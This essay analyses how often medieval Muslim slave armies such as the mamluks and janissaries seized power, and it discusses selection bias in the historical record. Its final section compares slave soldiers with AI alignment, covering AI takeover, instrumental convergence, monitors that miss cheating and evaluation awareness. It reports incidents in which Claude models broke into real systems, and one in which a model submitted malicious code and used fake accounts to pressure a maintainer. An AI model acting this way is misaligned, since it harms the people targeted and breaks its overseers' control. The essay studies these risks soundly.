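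The political scientist Lisa Blaydes worked out a similar argument with him. In an excerpt that the economist Chris Blattman quotes, they say that European kings could not afford foreign mercenaries after the fall of Rome, so they relied on local landowners to fight for them. These barons could resist a king who abused his power. Muslim rulers inherited more capable bureaucracies from the empires they conquered, and could use the taxes these bureaucracies collected to pay for soldiers from abroad. They therefore had less need to bargain with their own subjects.

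Blaydes and Chaney (2013) connect the limits on European kings with the kings' increasingly long reigns. A king who had to consult his barons gave up some power, but the barons had less reason to overthrow him. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, which gives an earlier version of their argument, suggests that slave armies may explain "why the Glorious Revolution occurred in England, not Egypt".

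Chaney's argument explains why a ruler might prefer a dangerous army to a safer one. A baron would demand concessions immediately, while a slave soldier might never rebel. But the word "avoid" implies more foresight than the first buyers could have had. Al-Mu'tasim was buying Turks some four centuries before English barons forced Magna Carta on King John, so he cannot have been trying to prevent a European system that did not yet exist. The argument only requires that he wanted soldiers who would not bargain with him, which is possible.

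Slave soldiers did eventually bargain. Baybars had to recognise his fellow officers' privileges before they would accept him as sultan in 1260, much as a European king might confirm his barons' rights. But these privileges went to a small foreign army, and Egyptian landowners and townsmen gained little from them.

### Good for the buyer, bad for the family

All these reasons for buying slaves could be sound even if the practice made most people worse off, including the buyers' own families. In an invented example, a ruler and his heir each have a 70 per cent chance of dying in power without a slave guard. A guard raises the ruler's chance to 85 per cent but cuts the heir's to 50 per cent. A ruler who puts himself first will buy the guard, even though it lowers the chance that both men die in power from 49 to 42.5 per cent. The heir then inherits the guard and may buy more slaves to protect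 himself from it.

The main objection to treating a thousand years of military slavery as proof that it worked is that a practice can spread and last because it helps each person who adopts it, even if it hurts the group. The long history of slave soldiers therefore cannot show that they did dynasties no harm, though the objection does not prove that they did harm.

Blaydes finds a similar conflict of interests among the mamluks. As a group they controlled most of Egypt's farmland, and the sultan granted individual mamluks shares of its revenue in return for service. A mamluk could not count on passing his grant to his son, so he had good reason to turn public land into something his family could keep. One way was to put it into a religious endowment, which the state was not supposed to seize and which let the founder set aside income for his descendants.

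Blaydes compared land surveys from the late fourteenth and late fifteenth centuries and found that the share of farmland in soldiers' grants fell while the share in endowments rose. She argues that this shrank the revenue that paid for the army and eventually left the sultanate open to conquest. The surveys are better evidence of the change in landholding than of its causes, and plague and disruptions to trade also weakened the state. But if she is right, the ban on inheritance helped keep the system going while slowly using up the land that paid for it, the kind of arrangement she calls "self-undermining".

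### Cairo in 1811, Istanbul in 1826

By the end of the eighteenth century, European armies had shown rulers another way to get good soldiers. Officers could drill ordinary men within months to fire muskets in close ranks, whereas a mamluk needed years of training. In 1798 Napoleon's infantry defeated the mamluks of Egypt near the Pyramids in a single afternoon.

The Ottomans let the mamluks survive when they conquered Egypt in 1517. Mamluk households kept buying boys, mostly from the Caucasus by the eighteenth century, and their leaders came to dominate the province. Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer backed by Albanian troops, became governor in 1805 and saw the mamluk leaders as rivals. On 1 March 1811 he invited them to a ceremony in the Citadel of Cairo. As they rode out through a narrow passage, his soldiers shut the gate and fired on them from above. Several hundred men probably died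 there, and his troops hunted down others across the country. Some of the survivors escaped up the Nile to Sudan.

Muhammad Ali invaded Sudan in 1820, partly to capture slaves for a new army. When most of the captives died, he conscripted Egyptian peasants instead. Some of them blinded themselves in one eye or cut off a finger to avoid service. The new army's first officers included mamluks from Muhammad Ali's household, whom a French veteran, Joseph Sève, trained at Aswan.

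In Istanbul, Mahmud II moved more slowly. After becoming sultan in 1808, he spent years putting men he trusted in command of the janissaries and strengthening his artillery. In May 1826 he announced a new drilled force that would take its first recruits from the janissaries, and he got senior janissary officers and jurists to approve it in writing. The janissaries rebelled in June. This time the religious leaders and many townspeople backed the sultan, and his gunners set the rebels' barracks on fire. Thousands of janissaries died in the fighting or were executed afterward, and Mahmud abolished the corps.

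The mamluks Muhammad Ali killed in 1811 belonged to rival households, and most of the janissaries Mahmud II suppressed in 1826 were free Muslims, so neither ruler was getting rid of slaves he had bought himself. Both had other troops ready before they attacked, as Saladin had in 1169. Mahmud filled his new regiments with Muslim subjects and trained them in European methods. In the 1840s the Ottoman government began choosing conscripts by lot.

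## Do remembered takeovers overstate how often the system failed?

Historians know far more about June 1826, when Mahmud II's gunners set fire to the janissaries' barracks, than about the decades in which janissaries guarded a sultan without incident. Chroniclers had no reason to write an entry for an uneventful year. If they recorded takeovers more often than quiet service, the surviving cases make military slavery look worse than it was, an error called selection bias.

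A short formula shows how large the error can be. Let *p* be the true share of slave armies that carried out a takeover, *a* the chance that a takeover left a usable record, and *b* the chance that a quiet army left one. Then:

recorded share = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that 20 of 100 hypothetical armies carried out a takeover and 80 did not, so *p* is 0.2. If *a* is 0.9, 18 of the 20 left a record. If *b* is 0.3, 24 of the 80 also left one. A historian who found every recorded army would count 18 takeovers among 42 armies, or 43 per cent, more than double the true rate of 20 per cent.

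The result depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, here three to one. A small bias can produce that ratio if it acts at several stages. A chronicler has to write about an army, someone has to preserve the manuscript, and a modern historian has to take an interest. If takeovers are one and a half times as likely to pass each of these stages, they are more than three times as likely to pass all of them.

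To estimate the true share of takeovers from the recorded share, we need to know how much more likely takeovers were to be recorded than quiet armies. A recorded share of 43 per cent means a true share of 43 per cent if both were equally likely to be recorded, 20 per cent if takeovers were three times as likely, and 7 per cent if they were ten times as likely. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it probably differed between kinds of takeover. The murder of a caliph was hard to miss, but an officer who quietly controlled a weak ruler might have preferred that nobody wrote about it.

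### How quiet armies disappear

Pipes's thirty-year rule counts back from the time slave soldiers became dominant, so it misses armies that never did. A footnote in his book leaves out such armies too, because he compiled it to support his claim that slaves often dominated states whose training systems are unknown. It lists ten dynasties that he says soldiers of slave origin founded between 900 and 1100, and two families that lost power to such men, the Ikhshidids of Egypt and the Hamdanids of Syria. Historians know almost nothing about how the soldiers in these twelve cases were recruited or trained. The list also needs checking, since at least two of the founding families, the Kalbids of Sicily and the Tujibids of Zaragoza, were Arab.

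Pipes supports his method by pointing out that where historians know of a training programme, slaves often became extremely powerful. His examples include the Seljuks, the Ottomans and Dar Fur, a sultanate in what is now western Sudan. Training may have made these slaves powerful, but writers may also have taken more interest in the schooling of men who went on to run the state. They would have had less reason to describe a school whose graduates stood guard for thirty years and retired.

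Evidence that a dynasty had no slave soldiers is scarce too. Pipes calls it "hard to find" and names only the Idrisids of Morocco as an apparent case. For many small states, then, historians cannot tell whether the ruler had no slave army or had one that caused no trouble.

Pipes, by contrast, set aside the slaves who became rulers, so his favourable remarks about long and faithful service do not come from a balanced count of outcomes.

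### The seventeen leading dynasties

Pipes's survey of seventeen leading dynasties is the nearest thing to a fixed list of cases. He chose those that governed the largest areas, lasted longest and most influenced Muslim institutions. Because he did not choose them for their takeovers, his list is more useful than a collection of famous murders for judging how often the system failed.

The Ayyubids are the only dynasty that Pipes explicitly describes as losing the throne to its own slaves. Most of the other endings below come from general political history, and question marks indicate codings that another historian could reasonably change.

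| Dynasty | Slave soldiers | Takeover by its slave soldiers | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umayyads, 661–750 | Not yet | None | The Abbasids' largely free army |
| Abbasids, 749–1258 | Yes | Palace control, deposition | The Mongols |
| Spanish Umayyads, 756–1031 | Yes | Deposition, breakaway | Leading men of Córdoba, after a civil war |
| Buyids, 932–1062 | Yes | Palace control in Baghdad (?) | The Seljuks in Iraq, a Kurdish chief in southern Iran |
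| Fatimids, 909–1171 | Yes | Palace control (?) | Saladin, a free officer |
| Ghaznavids, 977–1186 | Yes | Replacement, for a few weeks (?) | The Ghurids of Afghanistan |
| Seljuks, 1038–1194 | Yes | Palace control, breakaway | A descendant of one of their slaves (?) |
| Almoravids, 1056–1147 | Moderate use | None known | The Almohads |
| Almohads, 1130–1269 | Moderate use | None known | The Marinids, a Berber dynasty (?) |
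| Ayyubids, 1171–1250 in Egypt | Yes | Replacement | Their own mamluks |
| Delhi sultanate, 1206–1555 | Yes | Deposition, replacement, breakaway (?) | The Mughals (?) |
| Hafsids, 1228–1574 | Minor use | None known | The Ottomans |
| Mamluk sultanate, 1250–1517 | Yes | Deposition, replacement of ruling families (?) | The Ottomans |
| Ottomans, 1281–1924 | Yes, until 1826 | Deposition (?) | The Turkish parliament |
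| Safavids, 1501–1732 | Yes | None clear (?) | Afghan rebels, then Nadir, a free commander |
| Sharifs of Morocco, from 1511 | Yes | Deposition | The second of their two dynasties still reigns |
| Mughals, 1526–1858 | Erratic use | None known | The British |

The dates are the Middle East Forum's, except that it starts the Mughals in 1566, forty years after they took Delhi.

Several of the doubtful entries could change the score:

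- **Fatimids.** In 1074 Badr al-Jamali, an Armenian general who had begun as a slave, took over the government of Egypt. But the caliph had invited him, to get rid of unruly Turkish troops, and his original owner was a Syrian emir.
- **Ghaznavids.** Around 1052 a slave general named Tughril killed the sultan and many of the princes and took the throne. Within weeks another slave soldier killed him, and a surviving prince succeeded. The same corps therefore overthrew the dynasty and helped to restore it.
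- **Seljuks.** Tekish, the khwarazmshah who destroyed the last Seljuk sultan in 1194, was a great-great-grandson of the slave Anushtegin. It seems far-fetched to call this a slave's revolt, but without slave governors the Seljuks would not have had this particular enemy.
- **Almohads.** Some accounts say that a slave murdered the last caliph in 1269, others that he died fighting the Marinids. Even if a slave did kill him, that would not show that a slave army had turned on the dynasty.
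- **Ottomans.** Most of the depositions came when free men were replacing levied boys in the janissary corps, so they may not belong in a count of slave takeovers at all.

The Delhi sultanate is the hardest case to classify because, as the Middle East Forum notes, it was six dynasties. One of them, the Khaljis, lost the throne in 1320 to Khusrau Khan, a slave favourite who murdered the sultan and reigned for a few months. Counting Delhi as a single case, ended by the Mughals, would therefore leave out at least one dynasty that fell to a slave.

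### What the table says

Every dynasty in the table except the Umayyads used slave soldiers to some extent. Of those sixteen, only the Ayyubids (6 per cent) clearly lost their state for good to their own slaves. But at least eleven (69 per cent) suffered some kind of takeover, if the doubtful cases count. Defenders and critics of military slavery can therefore both cite the same table, depending on whether they define failure as permanent loss of the state or as any takeover.

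In four of the five dynasties without a clear takeover (the Almoravids, Almohads, Hafsids and Mughals), slave soldiers were not very important to the central government. Of the other twelve dynasties, all but the Safavids had a clear takeover. This suggests that dynasties that relied heavily on slave soldiers usually lost some control to them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because historians judge how important slave soldiers were partly by whether they took over.

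The list is also biased in favour of military slavery, because Pipes chose the dynasties partly for their longevity. Half of the sixteen that have ended lasted more than 250 years. A dynasty destroyed by its guards after forty years had little chance of being included. The list omits Ibn Tulun's family, which governed Egypt for 37 years, and the Ikhshidids, who governed it for 34 and lost control of their palace to Kafur. The Ayyubids, the one clear case of lasting replacement, had the shortest run of the seventeen, at 79 years in Egypt, and were presumably included because of their influence.

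The formula works for this bias too. Suppose again that 20 per cent of slave armies carried out a takeover, but that a dynasty which suffered one had a 30 per cent chance of getting onto the list, against 60 per cent for the others. The takeover rate on the list would then be 11 per cent. Two people could therefore count correctly and still arrive at 43 and 11 per cent for the same system, if one read only chronicles of palace murders and the other studied only great empires.

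These two biases do not usefully cancel out, so an average of the two kinds of list would describe neither. Lists of long-lasting dynasties include too few cases in which soldiers replaced the dynasty, because replacement would have ended it, but these dynasties lasted long enough for many rulers to be deposed. Lists of obscure dynasties include too few armies that left their rulers in place.

### Counting rulers, dynasties or years

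The Ottoman record looks worse if one counts rulers instead of dynasties. The dynasty counts as a success because no slave soldier ever replaced it, but eight of the fifteen reigns that began between 1618 and 1807 ended in deposition. The count of reigns better reflects a sultan's own risk of losing the throne, although slaves were not responsible for all eight depositions.

Counting rulers also gives violent states too much weight, because they go through rulers faster. For example, over sixty years one state might have twelve sultans, nine of them overthrown by guards, while its neighbour has three, who all die peacefully. Guards would have taken over in half of the states but overthrown nine of the fifteen rulers, or 60 per cent. The average reign would be eight years, even though reigns in the peaceful state averaged twenty. The violent state supplies twelve of the fifteen cases, so it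 dominates any average taken across rulers.

A small yearly risk can also become large over the life of a dynasty. If the chance of a takeover were 0.3 per cent in any year, an invented figure, the chance of getting through 200 years without one would be 0.997 to the power of 200, or about 55 per cent. The chance of at least one takeover would be about 45 per cent.

| Period | Chance of at least one takeover at 0.3 per cent a year |
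|---|---|
| A reign of 20 years | 6 per cent |
| 79 years, as long as the Ayyubids held Egypt | 21 per cent |
| 200 years | 45 per cent |
| 509 years, as long as the Abbasids lasted | 78 per cent |

Comparing the Abbasids' record with the Ikhshidids' would therefore be unfair without allowing for the extra 475 years in which the Abbasids' system could have failed.

The real risk surely varied from year to year. The murders at Samarra and the coup in Egypt suggest that it may have depended more on the number of successions than on the number of years. If each succession carried a 5 per cent risk, a dynasty whose rulers reigned for fifteen years on average would have about a 49 per cent chance of a takeover in two centuries. If its rulers averaged only six years, the chance would be 82 per cent.

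Dividing takeovers by years at least puts dynasties of different ages on the same scale. Apart from Morocco, the table has fifteen dynasties that used slave soldiers, which together lasted about 4,000 years. One lasting replacement in that time is a rate of about 0.025 per cent a year, far below the invented rate of 0.3 per cent. The true rate was probably higher, though we can't tell from the list by how much, because the total includes centuries when some of these dynasties had few or no slave soldiers, and the list over-represents dynasties that survived.

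### Compared with what?

Even an exact rate would not show whether slaves were more dangerous than the free men a ruler might have used instead.

Free men also overthrew rulers in the dynasties where slave soldiers mattered least. In the 1220s the Almohads' own chiefs, whose families had helped found the empire, removed two caliphs in three years. In 1719 two free noblemen, the Sayyid brothers, deposed the Mughal emperor Farrukhsiyar, who was then blinded and killed. They put a series of princes on the throne. These examples show that free soldiers were dangerous, but relying on them risks the same selection bias as relying on Samarra.

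The most ambitious attempt at a systematic comparison is Blaydes and Chaney's 2013 study, which took the lengths of reigns in Western Europe and the Islamic world from standard lists of dynasties. Reigns in the two regions were similar in length in the eighth century. After that, the reigns of Christian kings grew longer relative to those of Muslim sultans.

A longer reign could just mean a younger or healthier king, so they also looked at how reigns ended, using John Morby's handbook of the world's dynasties, which records which rulers lost power through overthrow or conquest. Their *Online Appendix for “The Feudal Revolution and Europe’s Rise”* gives the results for 1,574 rulers, grouped by the century in which they came to power. A positive number means that Western European rulers were more likely than Muslim rulers to lose their thrones this way.

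| Came to power in | Europe minus Islamic world, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 700–799 | +14 | 7 |
| 800–899 | +10 | 4 |
| 900–999 | −27 | 4 |
| 1000–1099 | −14 | 8 |
| 1100–1199 | −21 | 9 |
| 1200–1299 | −18 | 7 |
| 1300–1399 | −21 | 3 |
| 1400–1499 | −35 | 16 |

The standard error measures how uncertain each number is. A difference smaller than about two standard errors, like the one for the eleventh century, could easily be chance. But the later centuries together leave little doubt that Muslim rulers in these lists lost power by force more often.

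In the ninth century, European rulers were still more likely than Muslim rulers to lose their thrones, even though slave armies were spreading through the Islamic world and the Turks at Samarra deposed one caliph after another. The gap reversed only among rulers who took power after 900. Slave armies may have taken several generations to become dangerous, or European rulers may have become more secure for unrelated reasons.

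### Barons, land and the "mamluk cutoff"

Blaydes and Chaney favour the second possibility because they think barons who could restrain a king had less need to overthrow him. The online appendix adds a simple model in which soldiers with land also have more to lose. In the model, a country produces one unit of wealth, and soldiers control a share of the land that the ruler cannot take. A revolt has a fixed chance of success, and the soldiers take everything if they win and lose everything if they fail. They therefore revolt when the chance of success is greater than the share of the land they already hold. The appendix calls this threshold the "mamluk cutoff".

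Suppose a revolt has a 30 per cent chance of success. Barons who hold 40 per cent of the land stay loyal, because they would be giving up a certain 40 per cent for an average of 30, while slave soldiers who hold no land revolt because they have nothing to lose. The king with barons keeps 60 per cent of the wealth for certain, while the sultan with slave soldiers has a 70 per cent chance of keeping all of it, an average of 70 per cent. A ruler who thought only of this year's income would prefer the slaves, even though they were much more likely to overthrow him.

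The model assumes that the ruler does not mind risk, although a sultan whose gamble failed was often killed. It also assumes that landless soldiers revolt at every opportunity, whereas real slave corps could serve quietly for decades. The mamluks of Egypt lived off most of its farmland, and the model counts them as landless only because the sultan could take a man's grant away. The appendix deliberately sets aside the difference between such grants and land that soldiers owned outright.

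The appendix also covers rival explanations for the short reigns, including the possibility that Muslim states were larger and large states were harder to hold. In a second set of 2,820 rulers, there was no clear link between a state's size and the length of its reigns after 1000. The appendix then turns to Japan, which developed something like feudalism independently of Europe. The trend in reign length there changed around 1142, roughly when feudal institutions were emerging, and reigns eventually became longer. This gives the theory some support, but the result passes only the looser of two common statistical standards, and much else was changing in twelfth-century Japan.

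### Doubts about the explanation

According to the blog post *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, other social scientists have cited the study hundreds of times but historians have apparently ignored it, mainly because of the word "feudalism", which many medievalists no longer use. Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that the term had too many meanings, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the supposed system of lords, vassals and fiefs.

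The post praises the study and says social scientists can keep using the word, but it also corrects the history. Blaydes and Chaney begin their account with Charlemagne, who required landowners to supply troops, and with the stirrup, which made expensive heavy cavalry essential. According to the post, rulers relied on such levies long before Charlemagne, and cavalry charges with the lance date from the late eleventh or early twelfth century. If so, knights who fought this way cannot explain a gap that already appears among rulers who came to power in the tenth century.

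Rules of succession may explain the gap better. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that most Muslim dynasties did not adopt primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. A sultan with several wives could have many sons with equally good claims. Where everyone knew who the next king would be, courtiers had less reason to fight over the succession, and a young heir could safely wait.

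Smith (2025), in *Storm from the Steppes*, compared more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia between 1000 and 1799. Rulers reigned for just over fifteen years on average where a son normally succeeded his father, and about six years elsewhere. Smith attributes the difference largely to the cavalry armies of the Inner Asian steppe. In Smith's account, a state that depended on cavalry warfare needed a ruler who could lead it in person, so its customs let princes fight for the throne and the ablest win. Reigns were about a quarter longer at 1,000 kilometres from the steppe and about half again as long at 2,000.

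On this account, slave soldiers might be a symptom of a state's exposure to the steppe. The Turks in many slave corps came from there, so the states that could most easily buy them were often the ones most exposed to steppe armies and customs. A simple comparison of reigns cannot separate the effect of slave soldiers from the effect of that exposure. Succession rules may also be partly a result of stability, because a king who survives for thirty years is more likely to have a grown son to succeed him.

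Smith also cites Yuhua Wang's finding that Chinese emperors had longer and safer reigns than European rulers, which Wang attributes to the emperors' larger supply of eligible sons. This is a problem for any theory that depends on barons, because imperial China had no parliament of landowners to restrain the emperor. A ruler could apparently be secure without barons or slave soldiers if the succession was clear enough.

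The coding of dynasties is also a problem here. Smith describes the Mamluk sultanate as having no hereditary element, yet Qalawun's descendants held its throne for most of a century. These heirs were mostly powerless, so whether their reigns count as hereditary rule is a matter of judgement, and a table of 300 dynasties depends on hundreds of such judgements.

Blaydes and Chaney's study compares regions rather than armies, which is its greatest limitation as evidence about slave soldiers. It counts a sultan as deposed whether his own guards strangled him or the Mongols conquered his country. Its Islamic cases also mix states that depended on slave soldiers with states that barely used them. The figures make it hard to argue that slave armies gave Muslim rulers unusual security, but they do not show that the same rulers would have been safer with free troops.

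### The evidence that would settle it

To find the rate, someone would need a list of Muslim dynasties compiled without regard to how they ended, from the rise of Islam to about 1850. It should include the small ones and those with no slave soldiers. For every year of every reign it would record:

- roughly what part of the army and the palace guard were slaves or freedmen, judged from evidence earlier than any takeover
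- whether the ruler had bought these men himself or inherited them
- whether he lost power that year, and whether slaves, free soldiers, relatives or foreigners were responsible
- which kind of takeover it was
- how the succession worked, whether the state was at war, and whether it could pay its troops

One historian should code the armies and another how each reign ended, so that knowing a ruler was murdered does not lead the first historian to overrate how important his guards had been. Researchers could then compare the yearly risk to rulers from slave soldiers and from free soldiers, and check whether it jumped when an heir took over.

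Coins could help estimate how many dynasties are missing, because they survive from rulers whom chroniclers barely mention. Suppose that 60 dynasties in some region appear in chronicles, 50 appear on coins, and 30 appear in both. The chronicles would then include 30 of the 50 dynasties known from coins, or 60 per cent. If they included the same share of all dynasties, there were about 100, of which about 20 appear in neither source. Repeating the calculation separately for violent and quiet dynasties would give an estimate of *a* and *b*. But coins seldom show how a reign ended, and a dynasty too weak to strike coins was probably also too obscure for chroniclers to mention.

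The last difficulty is that frightened rulers bought more guards, so a high murder rate among rulers with many guards might only show that they had been right to be afraid. A better test would use a change in the supply of slaves that had nothing to do with a ruler's fears at home, such as the one caused by the Mongol invasions. The Middle East Forum notes that the turmoil greatly increased the supply of Central Asian slaves to the Ayyubids. A historian could compare rulers who had access to that market with rulers who did not, and see whose guards turned on them over the next fifty years. However, the Mongols threatened some of these states directly, so the comparison would have to account for that threat too.

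## What can these cases show about AI systems trained to be loyal?

AI companies train their systems to follow instructions and respect limits, and researchers call the problem of getting this right "alignment". A ruler who bought a boy and schooled him for years similarly wanted a servant who would stay obedient after becoming powerful. Yet few writers have compared AI systems with slave soldiers in any detail, and janissaries and palace guards seem to have attracted even less attention than mamluks.

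The fullest comparison is *al-Mamluk Takeover*, a half-joking essay about the Egyptian coup of 1250. It treats military slavery as a principal-agent problem, in which someone hands authority to an agent whose interests differ from his own. In the essay's version, the Ayyubids trained their mamluks to be perfectly obedient, and the mamluks gathered power until a crisis let them seize the state. Afterwards they also controlled the buying and training of new mamluks, which the essay likens to an AI system that can copy and adapt itself without human help. It concludes that "initial alignment is not a guarantee of enduring alignment". It adds that to overthrow their masters, the mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and stick together in a crisis, and did not need superhuman intelligence.

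That conclusion is reasonable, but the essay oversimplifies the story. Al-Salih Ayyub's servants hid his death because they were waiting for his son Turan Shah. The essay is wrong that they did so to steer the succession in their own interest. The mamluks killed Turan Shah only after he threatened their officers' positions. This version is in one way more troubling for AI developers. A search of al-Salih's barracks for a secret plot in 1248 would probably have found nothing, because the danger lay in how the men would react to a threat that nobody had yet made.

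### Loyal until powerful?

A pessimist could argue that in Egypt, training slave soldiers to be loyal worked only until they had power. AI systems mostly do as they are told, but they do not yet control armies or treasuries, so their obedience may not last if they gain that control.

The weakness of this argument is that people remember Egypt because it had a coup. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, has the same problem on a larger scale. It lists thirteen ways such a system could go wrong and matches each with past cases in which a similar pattern did serious harm, such as Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs and the East India Company's rise from trading firm to ruler. A catalogue like this can show that such harm is possible but not how likely it is, because it leaves out the cases that ended well. With slave soldiers, gaps in the chronicles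 probably add to the error.

The pessimist also can't explain betrayal by power alone. Al-Mu'tasim's Turkish commanders were already powerful under him and his first heir but killed neither. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha ran the Ottoman government and used his position to bring the sultan's son safely to the throne. Soldiers more often turned on a ruler when they had a new master, when the money ran out or when someone threatened their positions.

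Most slave soldiers probably never overthrew anyone, and rulers went on buying them for a thousand years, but neither fact proves that the system made soldiers loyal. Correcting for the chronicles' bias towards recording takeovers would lower the estimated takeover rate by an unknown amount. But an army missing from the chronicles may have been loyal, closely watched or too weak to try anything, and most recruits never had a chance to seize a palace. The practice lasted partly because it protected the men who bought the soldiers, while their heirs bore much of the risk.

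*At the end of the day my slaves are just a tool*, a parable on the online forum LessWrong, mocks this kind of confidence. Its slave owner assures doubters that if they watch his slaves "for a single day" they will see that slaves lack the boldness to usurp anyone. But even if he watched them all his life, he would not learn what they would do under a weaker master.

### When a failure cannot be reversed

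Even a low failure rate may be too high if nobody can recover from a single failure. Muslim states usually recovered from theirs. The Abbasid family kept the caliphate after the murders at Samarra, and Egypt under the mamluks kept its law and tax system and defeated the Mongols. *al-Mamluk Takeover* calls the coup of 1250 "a civilizational upgrade" and asks, half-jokingly, how we might be so lucky again.

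Egypt was lucky because its new sultans had good reason to leave most of society alone. They needed peasants to grow food, officials to collect taxes and religious scholars to vouch for them. AI systems that could run farms, factories and armies by themselves would not depend on people in this way. Freestone makes a similar point about human rulers in *The perennial alignment problem*, observing that leaders who neither need nor fear their people are called tyrants.

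A simple calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that servants have *N* opportunities to take over, that they succeed in a share *q* of them, and that a share *r* of the takeovers is permanent. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of avoiding permanent loss is:

(1 − *qr*)^*N*

In an invented example, a state's servants have 100 opportunities to seize power and a 1 per cent chance of doing so each time. If the state recovers from nineteen takeovers in twenty, it has about a 95 per cent chance of escaping permanent loss. If every takeover is permanent, the chance falls to 37 per cent. Raising it back to 95 per cent would require servants twenty times as reliable, with one takeover in every 2,000 opportunities. A record that was good enough for the Ottoman state might therefore not be good enough for AI if an AI takeover could not be reversed.

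Not every AI failure would be permanent. An AI system that misused one company's computers would be easier to stop than one that commanded a country's weapons. *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's assessment of the dangers from its own models, makes a similar distinction, with separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. It considers catastrophic harm from either "likely to be mitigated" if the company knows about the model's flaw or the flaw appears only in certain contexts. It calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" if a severe flaw affected a model's conduct everywhere and nobody had found it, though it considers such a flaw very unlikely to exist.

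### How AI systems differ from slave soldiers

Slave soldiers wanted what people usually want. Wasif, for example, had estates to protect and sons to provide for, so a sensible caliph could have predicted what would frighten him. But an AI system has no family and does not grow old, and it may have learned aims in training that its developers did not intend and would not easily guess.

Some researchers expect an AI system trained to be loyal to seek power anyway. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* sets out the argument, called "instrumental convergence", that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. *al-Mamluk Takeover* presents the killing of Turan Shah as an example. But ordinary ambition and fear explain what the mamluks did, so their case cannot show whether the theory is true of machines.

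A twelve-year-old boy from the steppe also had a language, a family and some idea of right and wrong before his training began, and some of the Turks at Samarra may have been grown men when they were captured. Their masters could only build on what was there. An AI company has more control because it shapes its model from the beginning. The contrast is only partial, though, since a model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and the company trains its conduct afterwards.

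Rulers could outnumber a troublesome corps or replace it, as Saladin and Mahmud II did. A company can also replace a model, but it can run many copies of that model at once, and all of them may share the same fault. The mamluks in a corps differed more from one another, and their quarrels sometimes saved the ruler.

Copying has advantages too, because it lets developers test a model in ways that no sultan could test a young mamluk. They can put the same model through a thousand different simulated crises, see how often it rebels, retrain it if they dislike the result, and run the tests again. This is probably the best reason to expect AI developers to do better than the sultans. But it holds only as long as the system doesn't resist retraining, and slave officers often resisted when a new ruler tried to replace them.

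### Servants who obey too well

A perfectly loyal army would have solved al-Mu'tasim's problem, but his subjects might not have welcomed it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a few people could use AI to seize power, starts from the fact that rulers have always needed human soldiers, who can refuse orders. AI forces loyal to one leader would remove this check. The study notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter would not need to control the whole army.

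The history of slave soldiers supports this worry at least as much as it supports fears of rebellion. Rulers bought foreign boys partly because they had no opinion about who ought to rule. If training made AI systems more reliably loyal than these soldiers were, it would matter a great deal whose orders the systems obeyed and whether they would refuse unlawful ones.

Some people also object to perfect obedience for the servant's sake. *al-Mamluk Takeover* jokes in a footnote that readers who conclude that using AI agents is like owning slave soldiers should go outside. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the idea more seriously for future systems that might be persons. In *Against Safety and Alignment*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses Klara, the robot companion in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, who is gentle, deferential and harmless. He argues that nobody should build such a being, because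 her makers gave her the intelligence to value herself as an equal but not the self-respect. If he is right, training an AI system to be perfectly loyal could be a serious wrong. The boys sold at Samarqand were persons, whether or not an AI system could be one.

### What AI tests can measure

Historians do not know how many slave armies there were, and chroniclers would have left out the uneventful ones. People who test AI systems can count every test they ran, including those in which nothing notable happened.

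Some failures can go uncounted even when the total is known. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures cheating, which it defines as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules forbid. AISI uses another AI model to read the records of each run, and it treats its rates as minimum estimates because this monitor may miss some cases. The problem may get worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

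The total used to calculate a failure rate should also include only cases in which failure was possible. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. In most of the 481 million records the model probably had no chance to break into anything, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. The same problem arises if a slave corps's record of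 loyalty includes years it spent in barracks far from the palace, when it had little chance to turn on the ruler.

When a model did have the chance, the rate could be much higher. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real harm. The test ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking, so the 21 per cent figure does not describe ordinary use.

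A model may also behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic looked for this with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of its audit records, it found signs that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. So when newer models do better, the reason may be unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement since Mythos 5.

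Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's challenge in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, just as a courtier's good behaviour in front of the sultan is weak evidence of what he will do later.

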